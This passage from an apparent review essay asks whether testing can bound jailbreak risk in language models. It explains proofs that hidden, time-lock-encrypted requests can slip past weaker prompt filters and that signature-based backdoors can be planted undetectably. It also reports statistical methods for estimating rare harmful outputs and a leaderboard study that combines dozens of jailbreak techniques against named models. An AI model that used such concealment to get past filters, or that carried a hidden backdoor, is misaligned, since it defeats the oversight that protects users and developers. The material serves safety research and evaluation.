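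The third argument is that permitted pieces can add up to a forbidden whole. A criminal might ask in separate conversations for several ordinary pieces of software and then join them into spyware. Each answer is harmless, so checking answers one at a time gives no reason to block any of them. In the extreme case, a model with only two permitted answers could still reveal a forbidden text if those answers stood for the digits 0 and 1. At eight digits a character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 separate conversations.

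The attacker has to know how to combine the pieces. Any model that can print the alphabet has in a sense supplied every forbidden text, but only to someone who already knows the text. Of the three arguments, this one best matches recorded misuse, such as the 2025 espionage campaign. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by monitoring users and limiting what a model can access.

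### A filter weaker than the model

A perfect filter might exist but be too slow to use. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter that reads each prompt before the model does and has much less computing power than the model. Developers usually want a filter like this because it keeps costs down. Its builders can send the model as many trial prompts as they like beforehand, but the filter has no access to the model's internals.

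The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. One version asks for

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

which is the remainder when $r$, after being squared $t$ times in a row, is divided by $n$. The puzzle-maker gets $n$ by multiplying two secret prime numbers. With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 55$, ten squarings lead to the answer 16. Somebody who knows that 55 is 5 times 11 can replace the exponent 1,024 with 24 and reach the same answer sooner. The saving is trivial here. With primes hundreds of digits long and $t$ at a billion, the puzzle-maker needs a few thousand multiplications while everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, needs a billion, and they can't save time by sharing the work among many computers.

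Suppose the puzzle takes the model a second to solve, and the filter has a hundredth of the model's computing power and must decide just as quickly. The filter will run out of time before it finds the solution. An attacker can use the solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request, and the encrypted request looks like random digits.

The attacker also has to make the prompt look innocent. A program that writes harmless prompts makes random choices between words, so the attacker feeds it the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of random digits. The resulting prompt is as natural as any other the program writes. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter could tell such prompts from innocent ones only by solving the puzzle much faster than cryptographers think possible.

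The theorem therefore proves that for some models, no sufficiently weak prompt filter works. It does not prove this for every model, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct is contrived, since no ordinary chatbot searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. They argue that contrived flaws in cryptography have often come before real attacks, such as the theft of more than 60 million dollars from a programme on the Ethereum network in 2016. A more ordinary version of the same gap appeared when GPT-4 answered encoded requests. A small classifier in front of a much more capable model could easily miss requests that the model understands.

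Ball and colleagues' proof no longer applies if the filter is as powerful as the model, but such a filter takes about as much compute to run as the model, and somebody has to make sure that the filter itself is safe. They also prove that even much stronger filters fail if the model helps the attacker by sharing a secret key with them.

Their theorem about filtering answers works against a filter with more computing time than the model, but it requires an unusual kind of harm, in which dangerous content is locked inside ordinary-looking text and unlocked only in the outside world. They grant that a filter for answers is easy to build where harmful answers are easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't cover plain instructions for a weapon. It also doesn't cover a classifier that reads the model's internal state, like the probe in Anthropic's latest system, because by the time a model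 obeys a hidden request it must have represented that request internally.

### A hidden failure near every input

Of the four original results, the one in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) bears most directly on testing. The paper came out before ChatGPT and concerns programs that sort inputs into classes. In its main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company is dishonest and wants to sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

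The trick uses digital signatures, the method by which a computer checks that a software update really comes from its maker. The maker has a secret key that produces a valid signature for any message. Anybody can check a signature with a matching public key, but without the secret key nobody can feasibly produce one. The company trains an honest loan program $h$ and then adds a signature check:

$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the opposite of } h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

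To change the decision on any application, the company hides a signature of the rest of the application in its least important digits. Every application therefore has a nearly identical version that gets the wrong answer. A tester without the secret key can't feasibly find even one input on which the programs with and without this backdoor differ, because that would require forging a signature. This holds for adaptive tests as well as fixed lists, as long as they finish in a reasonable time. It also holds for any scheme that certifies a system's resistance only by submitting inputs and checking the outputs. If the scheme passes the program without the backdoor, it must almost always pass the one with it, because it gets the same answers from both.

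The proof assumes a malicious trainer, so it gives no reason to think that an honest developer's model has a failure near every input. The signature check won't appear by accident. The proof also assumes that secure signatures exist, as nearly all online commerce does. Someone who read the program's code might find the check, because the construction doesn't hide it. For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can hide a backdoor even from a tester who has the full network and its training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. They have no such proof for large language models.

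Anyone may stumble on an ordinary jailbreak, but a backdoor that can't be found without a key is hidden from most attackers as well as from testers. The danger comes from the trainer and anyone who buys the key from the trainer. This is a real concern for a company that buys a safety classifier from a supplier it doesn't trust, since the supplier could sell others a way past it.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest remedies that don't depend on finding the backdoor. A trainer could prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed training procedure, if the customer also controls the random numbers. This is harder when the customer is paying for expertise and there is no agreed procedure. The customer could also add random noise to each input and average the program's answers, so that small changes to the input stop mattering. This guarantee covers only changes below a chosen size, and a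 trainer who knows the size can design a backdoor that needs larger ones. The signature backdoor can also survive some further training by the customer. An outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data has less power than a dishonest trainer, and Goldwasser and colleagues think existing methods would probably detect the attempt.

### From existence to price

Most of these theorems prove that a failure exists, or that no method can exclude it in every case. They don't show how hard it would be to find one in a particular product. A four-digit bicycle lock has a combination that opens it, but the lock is still useful because a thief would have to try up to 10,000 combinations.

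The theorem of Wolf and colleagues comes closest to measuring how difficult an attack is, because it sets an upper limit on how long the prompt needs to be. But a short prompt can be very hard to find. There are an enormous number of ways to choose 26 sentences, and the proof relies on a component that the attacker doesn't have to select them. Their experiment with a substitute for that component suggests that this obstacle may be small for an open model and a mild kind of bad behaviour. The experiment is poor evidence about a commercial system with several classifiers and a team that bans accounts.

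The expected harm from jailbreaks depends on how often attackers get past the safeguards, but Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't determine how likely an attack is to succeed. If better safeguards cut the bypass rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, the expected harm falls by a factor of a hundred, other things being equal, without contradicting any of the theorems. Defenders can also remove conditions that a proof depends on. A limit on prompt length hinders the attack in Wolf's theorem, and the proof about codes doesn't hold for a filter that reads the whole exchange.

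The results do show that a supplier can't truthfully promise a filter that handles every possible program correctly. They also show that an auditor who has only questioned a model from outside can't certify that an untrusted trainer hid nothing in it, however many questions the auditor asked. Amer and colleagues think that rules that forbid a system from ever producing text with a certain meaning or effect are badly written for the same reason. They would instead have each rule state how many errors it allows, in what kind of use, and against what kind of attacker.

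## The case that testing can bound the risk

Nobody tests an airliner's software on every input it could receive. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on computers to fly, although the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it could not fully verify the software. Defenders of testing would judge language models by a similar standard. No safety-critical industry tests exhaustively, so they don't think the lack of exhaustive tests should settle whether testing can bound the risk. They would instead estimate how likely a failure is, or how much an attacker has to spend to cause one, and a finite number of tests can provide evidence about both.

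### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose a tester draws attack prompts at random from a fixed source, such as a program that writes them, and sends each one to a model once. Let $p$ be the failure rate, the chance that a prompt from this source gets the forbidden result. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model passes all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$.

A model with a high failure rate would be very unlikely to pass them all. The tester can therefore reject every value of $p$ that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left is the 95 per cent upper limit:

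$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests. One failure in 1,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.47 per cent.

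A low failure rate may still be too high if attackers can keep trying. If the true rate is one in 100,000, an attacker who makes 100,000 independent tries has a

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{100{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

chance of at least one success. A tester who ran 1,000 tests on the same model would have had a clean run 99 times out of 100. The bound is therefore more useful when a developer also bans accounts that send suspicious requests, because few attackers will then get 100,000 tries.

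Two practical problems can make the limit too low. First, the tests may not be independent. If a tester makes 1,000 prompts by rewording ten requests, and the model treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the tests provide little more evidence than ten would. Second, the judge may miss violations. If it misses 16.4 per cent of harmful answers, like the judge in the MLCommons benchmark, 1,000 apparently clean tests would support a limit of 0.36 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

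### Where aviation testing runs out

The three-over-$n$ rule requires an impractical number of tests when the failure rate has to be extremely low. Some safety-critical systems have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that this requirement prompted two software researchers to study how anyone could check it. Under the rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

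In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered whether evidence other than testing could support a claim of ultrahigh dependability. They looked at models that extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs, calculations based on a system's structure, and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that none of these could usually support such a claim, and that combining them helps, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, also found that the standard statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing.

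This work limits what testers can claim, but it doesn't make testing pointless. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest", but a modest claim can still be useful. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

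A large AI developer can probably run three million tests, since it can run many copies of a model at once, but it can't run three billion for every kind of harm. Whether a failure rate of one in a million is low enough depends on the harm and on how many people try. At that rate, a million attempts a day would produce one failure a day on average. A developer might accept that if the failures were insults, but not if they were instructions for making a chemical weapon.

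### When the attacker chooses the prompts

The main objection to this kind of testing is that the limit applies only to the source the tester drew prompts from, and an attacker will use a different one. Suppose no prompt is more than $k$ times as likely to come from the attacker as from the tester's source. The attacker's success rate is then at most $k$ times the rate the tester was measuring, so $n$ clean tests limit it to about $3k/n$.

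If $k$ is 10, the tester can make up for the difference by running ten times as many tests. But if the attacker keeps sending one prompt that the tester's source would produce once in a billion draws, $k$ is a billion. Three million clean tests then give an upper limit of 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

Applying the rule to the 569,000 unsuccessful queries in Anthropic's bounty programme gives a limit of about one in 190,000, yet outside experts then found universal jailbreaks for the same system. The rule applies to queries drawn at random, whereas the participants chose theirs and learned from the replies, so this result doesn't refute it. But it does show that even a very large number of failed attacks may reveal little about what a different group of attackers can do.

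Even ordinary rewording can greatly change the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to create jailbreaks. They then estimated how likely open models were to give a harmful answer to each version. For Microsoft's Phi-4, they put the chance at five in a trillion for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and at 1.5 in a thousand for its worst rewording, about 300 million times higher. Testing only the original wording would have revealed almost nothing about the risk from other wordings.

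Defenders of testing can reply that tests should include rewordings, role-plays, ciphers and whatever else attackers use. The resulting limit on risk applies to people who copy known techniques, as many criminals do, but not to those who invent a new technique or adapt an old one to the particular system. Researchers have broken many published defences by adapting their attacks.

### Probabilities too small to sample

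Nobody could have found a chance of five in a trillion by sending a request over and over. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by pushing its internal state away from refusal, along a direction like the one that Zhao and colleagues measured. They then collected answers from the unsafe version and gave each harmful one a weight to correct for its being too common there:

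$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an answer, the fraction compares how likely the two versions are to write it, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one.

Suppose that the unsafe version gives 200 harmful answers in 1,000, and that it is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. Each then counts as a ten-thousandth of an answer. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is $200 / (1{,}000 \times 10{,}000)$, or one in 50,000. A tester who sampled the original model directly would need 50,000 answers on average to see one that was harmful.

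For five open models, the method's estimates matched those from direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. The checks used 10,000 direct samples for each request, too few to confirm estimates as low as five in a trillion. The method also requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a commercial model without the developer's help.

Angell and colleagues also showed why testing one answer per request isn't enough. They sent models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo 3, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

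Counts like these are very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63 per cent of requests would appear to have drawn a harmful answer even from a perfectly safe model. Olmo's 17.9 per cent is well below that, so the judge must wrongly flag safe answers less often, at least on Olmo's refusals.

#### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling still requires the tester to find some failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that might work when the tester can't find any. They ran tiny models with one, two or four layers about 4.3 billion times each to measure how often a random prompt made a chosen token the model's top prediction. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested how close each estimation method could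 get with only 65,536 runs.

One of their methods works without a prompt that makes the model fail. It records the model's internal state on ordinary prompts and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, so 65,536 real states become about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial states that would produce the chosen token.

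This approach did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton think, with good reason, that it is still worth developing, because an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. This would be true of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input thoroughly, because the probability can be estimated by treating the hash as random.

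Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest tokens, methods that search for failing prompts often find none and return an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's method instead breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the program keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and sets a higher threshold for the next step.

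Parulekar and Liu's estimates were less biased overall, but the older recombination method could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. The older method tends to overestimate, which someone checking for catastrophic failures might well prefer. All of this work concerns one token from a very small model, whereas a harmful answer from a commercial system takes hundreds of tokens and can be written in many ways.

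Developers could also use such methods to make failures rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a proof of concept in which a trained sampler looks for a model's bad answers, and further training makes those answers less likely.

#### What lies behind a refusal

Two models can refuse the same request and still differ in how close they came to answering it. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* by following the openings of many possible answers. They kept at most the two most likely continuations at each token, which gives up to 256 openings after eight tokens. Another model judged which openings were harmful, and the researchers added up the probabilities of those.

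Researchers tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests. All four refused every plain request when they gave only their most predictable answer, so a test of that one answer would have rated them equally safe. But in the tree of possible answers, the total probability of harmful ones was 21 per cent for a Mistral model and between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent for the other three.

The measure also helped predict real failures. Kapoor and colleagues put 30 of the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates and sampled 100 answers to each combination. Combinations with a higher probability of harmful answers in the tree usually produced harmful answers more often. For a given request, the template that scored highest in the tree succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as one chosen at random.

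Eight tokens is only a few words, though, so the judge often has to rate an answer before it is clear where the answer is going, and the tree leaves out all the less likely openings. The ranking of models also changed under attack. With the best template, the harmful probability was 78 per cent for Mistral but about 91 per cent for two Qwen models that had looked far safer on plain requests. So even a precise measurement on plain requests can be a poor guide to how a model handles jailbreaks.

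### Forecasting the worst prompt

Much of the danger may come from the few prompts that work best. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how effective the best prompt in a large set would be by testing a much smaller set. For each prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer contains the forbidden content. This is more informative than trying each prompt once, because a prompt that fails on its first try may have a chance of one in 100 or one in a billion.

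Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly that of the best prompt in a set of $n$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple relationship when $n$ is large:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-c}$$

The tester finds the constants $C$ and $c$ by fitting a line to the ten most effective prompts in the small set. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, $-\log Q$ shrinks by the same factor. For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 works one time in 100 million ($10^{-8}$) and the best in 1,000 works one time in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has halved, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the best in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the best in 100,000. The tester could predict a prompt that works one time in ten without having seen one that works more often than one time in 10,000.

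The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had a model without refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how well the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 would work. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. This difference matters for safety because a developer that relies on a forecast that is too low may release a dangerous model.

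To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one specific sentence, although it could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and looked for a key term. In 75 per cent of cases in that test, they correctly forecast whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the trend stays linear that far. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. It handles the problem of scale well but doesn't answer the objection about attackers' choice of prompts.

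### How success grows with more tries

If every request had the same chance $p$ of getting past the safeguards on each try, the share that succeeded within $N$ tries would be $1-(1-p)^N$. Real requests differ in their chances, which slows the attacker down. Suppose that half the requests succeed on one try in ten and the other half on one try in 1,000. Within 100 tries, about 55 per cent of all requests would succeed, because nearly all the easy ones would and most of the hard ones wouldn't. If every request had the average chance, about 5 per cent a try, 99 per cent would succeed.

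Researchers have therefore looked for a curve that fits attacks in which a program keeps sending randomly altered versions of a request. Earlier studies fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries has a similar proportional effect, and one reported a switch to exponential growth at high numbers of tries. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both findings, arguing that the exponent keeps changing as the number of tries grows and that the apparent switch could come from using a limited set of requests. Once only the hardest request in a set is left, the chance that the model keeps refusing it falls exponentially with further tries.

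If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a few tries will overstate how well a model resists many. His alternative has five parameters. Fitted on up to 100 altered versions of each request, it predicted results for up to 10,000. He tested it on open models with three to nine billion parameters. His alternative assumes that each alteration is independent of the others, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each failure.

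### Failure types nobody has seen

A tester who has found several jailbreaks may want to know how likely the next success is to be of a new kind. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good devised an estimate for such problems during their wartime codebreaking. If $f_1$ is the number of types that have turned up exactly once in $n$ tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

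To see why, we can treat each test in turn as if it were the last. It would have revealed a new type only if no other test had shown that type, which is true of exactly $f_1$ tests. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 random attack attempts on the assistant from the bicycle-lock example. Forty succeed, and the tester sorts them into nine types, three of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt will reveal a tenth type is 3 in 10,000.

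The estimate also predicts the success rate after repairs. If the developer completely fixes all nine known types, the rate should fall from 40 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who draws 10,000 attempts from the same source still has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

If no attempt succeeds, $f_1$ is zero and so is the estimate. That doesn't prove that the rate is zero, so the tester should use the three-over-$n$ limit instead. The estimate also depends on what counts as a type, and jailbreaks are as hard to sort into types as prompts are to sort into classes. A tester who counts every role-play as one type will have fewer types that appeared only once, and so a lower estimate, than one who counts playing a pirate and playing a locksmith as different types.

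### From red-team hours to expected harm

A failure rate doesn't show how much damage to expect. In other industries, companies often have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes what one might look like for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The novices are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

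Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. A red team then tries to get the answers, and the developer records how much time each member spends per fulfilled request. The developer doesn't ban anyone in the main test. When it would have banned a red-teamer, it adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account, which a separate team has measured.

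The next step is to estimate how much this extra time reduces the danger. Suppose that novices make $a$ attempts a year, that each success does damage $D$, and that $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who persists for time $t$. If $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to persist, the expected harm per year is

$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

Safeguards delay the attacker. If someone could make $r$ requests in $r/Q$ days without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards takes another $E(r)$ days, then

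$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\bigl(r/Q + E(r)\bigr) = p_{\text{without}}(r/Q)$$

Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that would have happened without the assistant.

In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year. Each attacker needs the assistant to answer 100 requests, and has a 10 per cent chance of success with all the answers and no chance otherwise. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 20 days and 30 per cent of attackers will persist that long, so there are $10 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ successes a year. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days. Only 4 per cent of attackers will persist for 80 days, so successes fall to 0.04 a year. If there would have been 0.01 successes a year without the assistant, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years.

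Someone may also find and post a universal jailbreak after release, so the red team in Clymer and colleagues' example keeps working, and the developer promises to respond within a month. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to use the answers. They acknowledge that this plan wouldn't work for attacks that take only a few days.

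The red-team hours are the strongest part of the argument because people can measure them, and FAR.AI has estimated the cost of jailbreaking real systems. The weakest part is the estimate of how long attackers will persist, which comes from expert judgement because there is no good way to survey people who are planning a massacre. If 15 per cent of the attackers in the invented case, rather than 4 per cent, would persist for 80 days, the assistant would add 0.14 successes a year, nearly five times as many. More red-teaming wouldn't show which percentage was right.

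Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest guessing the parameters cautiously, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms. A developer can at least publish the guesses, so that critics can vary them and see how much the result changes. The calculation also leaves out experts and well-funded groups, like the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign, who may persist much longer than any novice.

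## How testability depends on the size of the attack space

The number of possible inputs partly determines how long an attacker has to keep trying. A 20-token sentence can take about $10^{100}$ forms, but that number alone doesn't determine how hard a safeguard is to test.

### Three sizes

A request of 100 letters can be capitalised in $2^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$. If a safeguard converts every message to lower case before checking it, testing one of these versions in effect tests them all, because the safeguard checks the same text each time. Without the conversion, capitals may change the result, so one test no longer covers every version. The conversion leaves the number of possible inputs unchanged but reduces the effective size of the space, which is the number of inputs that differ in ways that can affect the safeguard's result.

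The inputs an attacker can find are a separate set, which depends on the attacker. A thief copying prompts from a forum might try fifty in an afternoon. A specialist with an automated search can try millions, including some that no forum has. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that finding a jailbreak took about five hours of expert time for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

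Of the three, the total number of inputs matters least to a tester. The effective size determines whether a finite set of tests can cover everything, and the attacker's reach determines how much risk is left when it can't. Both are hard to measure. A tester needs to understand how the safeguard works to know the effective size, and that is easy for a rule like the one about capitals but very hard for a trained model.

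Some researchers have tried to estimate test coverage from activity inside the model. Zhou (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that normal queries and jailbreaks activate significantly different sets of neurons, the model's basic computing units. *RACC* (2026) measures how many safety-related concepts and combinations of them a test suite activates. Adding synonyms of existing prompts barely raised the score. On one collection of prompts, adding jailbreaks raised a measure of combinations by 27 per cent on average, about twice the gain from the ordinary additions used for comparison.

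A tester could use such a score to notice that the last thousand rewordings added almost nothing. But the score wouldn't show that the suite is complete, because a new jailbreak may work through something the score doesn't track.

### FAR.AI's building blocks

FAR.AI, the non-profit that tests models for developers, instead mapped what an ordinary attacker could find. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, adapted most of them and added a few of their own. They treated each technique as a building block. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for example inside a role-play, and 21 support it, for example with a false claim of authority. Another 17 transform the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image, and six are fixed follow-up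 messages to send after the model's first reply.

An attack has one core strategy, any number of supporting techniques, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. That allows more than 100 million valid combinations, too many to run. Timm and colleagues therefore tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, and the red-teamer didn't tailor the attacks to any particular model.

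A July 2026 study compared four leading models on 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. To save money, it first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half were tried on another 24, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

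| Model | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Found with expert guidance (of 500) | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |

The two models without a universal jailbreak seem to have been protected in different ways. When the researchers sent the requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one before Fable could answer. OpenAI's system blocked most of the biological and cyber requests in this way but few of the others, and the model itself refused nearly all the rest.

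Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models, but the automatic graders that decided whether each answer was harmful may have missed some. When people checked a sample, the graders had missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67 per cent and usually fall short of the three-quarters threshold. The miss rate can't be that high for every attack, since the same graders found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an older Grok model. Still, the true counts are probably higher than the published ones, because the graders wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of the answers that weren't jailbreaks.

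Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. Jailbreaks can make a model less accurate, a loss known as the jailbreak tax, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. If that is right, the missing check matters less for these models than it would have for models from 2024.

### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain.

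An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagined someone who draws combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, and gives the promising ones a full test of 103. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. With the notation slightly simplified, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = c \times \bigl[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\bigr] \times \frac{n}{W} \times D$$

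Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt, $s$ is the average chance that a combination passes the first screen, and the bracket is the average number of attempts spent on each combination. Of the $n$ combinations in the pool, $W$ are expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries about $n/W$ of them to find one that passes. $D$ raises the cost when the successes are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. Excluding biology, the formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain.

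For Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, $W$ is close to zero and the cost has no upper limit. Timm and colleagues get a lower bound by replacing $W$ with 3, based on the three-over-$n$ rule. With no successes in 1,000 random combinations, they estimate that an attacker would need at least 333 combinations on average, at a cost of about $14,200.

They describe the $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95 per cent confidence, if a jailbreak exists. But their argument sets a minimum only for the average cost, and a particular attacker could spend less. At a success rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker has a 26 per cent chance of finding a jailbreak within the first 100 combinations. The dollar figure is also rough. It is the same for every model and domain where no jailbreak was found, although the formula uses each model's own prices, and it doesn't change if the attacker screens combinations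 first.

The bound also allows for many jailbreaks. In a pool of 100 million combinations, three in 1,000 would be 300,000 that work.

### What guidance changes

On Grok, the share of combinations that worked rose from 6.3 per cent with random search to 77 per cent with expert guidance. Finding one that works would take about 16 tries on average with random search, but only one or two with the red-teamer's list. On Gemini, the share rose from 1.8 to 46 per cent, which reduces the average number of tries from 56 to about two. Guided jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

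The expert red-teamer searched the same space with the same 67 techniques, but the probability of choosing each one changed. The red-teamer kept using a few that tend to work and left out others that made no difference or even reduced the chance of success.

This is why a bound from random search doesn't carry over to a skilled attacker. Suppose that a jailbreak of some model requires one particular core strategy, one particular transformation and three particular supporting techniques. A random combination has the right strategy one time in 23 and the right transformation one time in 18, counting "none" as an option. If it includes each supporting technique half the time, it has all three one time in eight. The chance of getting everything right is

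$$\frac{1}{23} \times \frac{1}{18} \times \frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{3{,}312}$$

A tester who runs 1,000 random combinations will miss this jailbreak about three times in four, but an attacker who has read about it on a forum needs only one try. The tester's bound is still correct for someone who chooses combinations at random, but few people who want a weapon will keep choosing at random.

Random search may still show where a model is weak. Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the success rates for the two kinds of search had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. But that comparison includes only models that had failed, and random search can't show where a model is weak if it finds no failures.

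The failure of all 500 guided combinations against Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore better evidence than the $14,200. It suggests that an attacker with some experience who combines well-known techniques without adjusting them will probably fail. It isn't evidence about attackers who work differently. The study excluded methods that repeatedly revise an attack based on the model's answers because they were too expensive to run at this scale, although Timm and colleagues say they can be especially effective against the most robust models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that passed.

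### Covering combinations without trying them all

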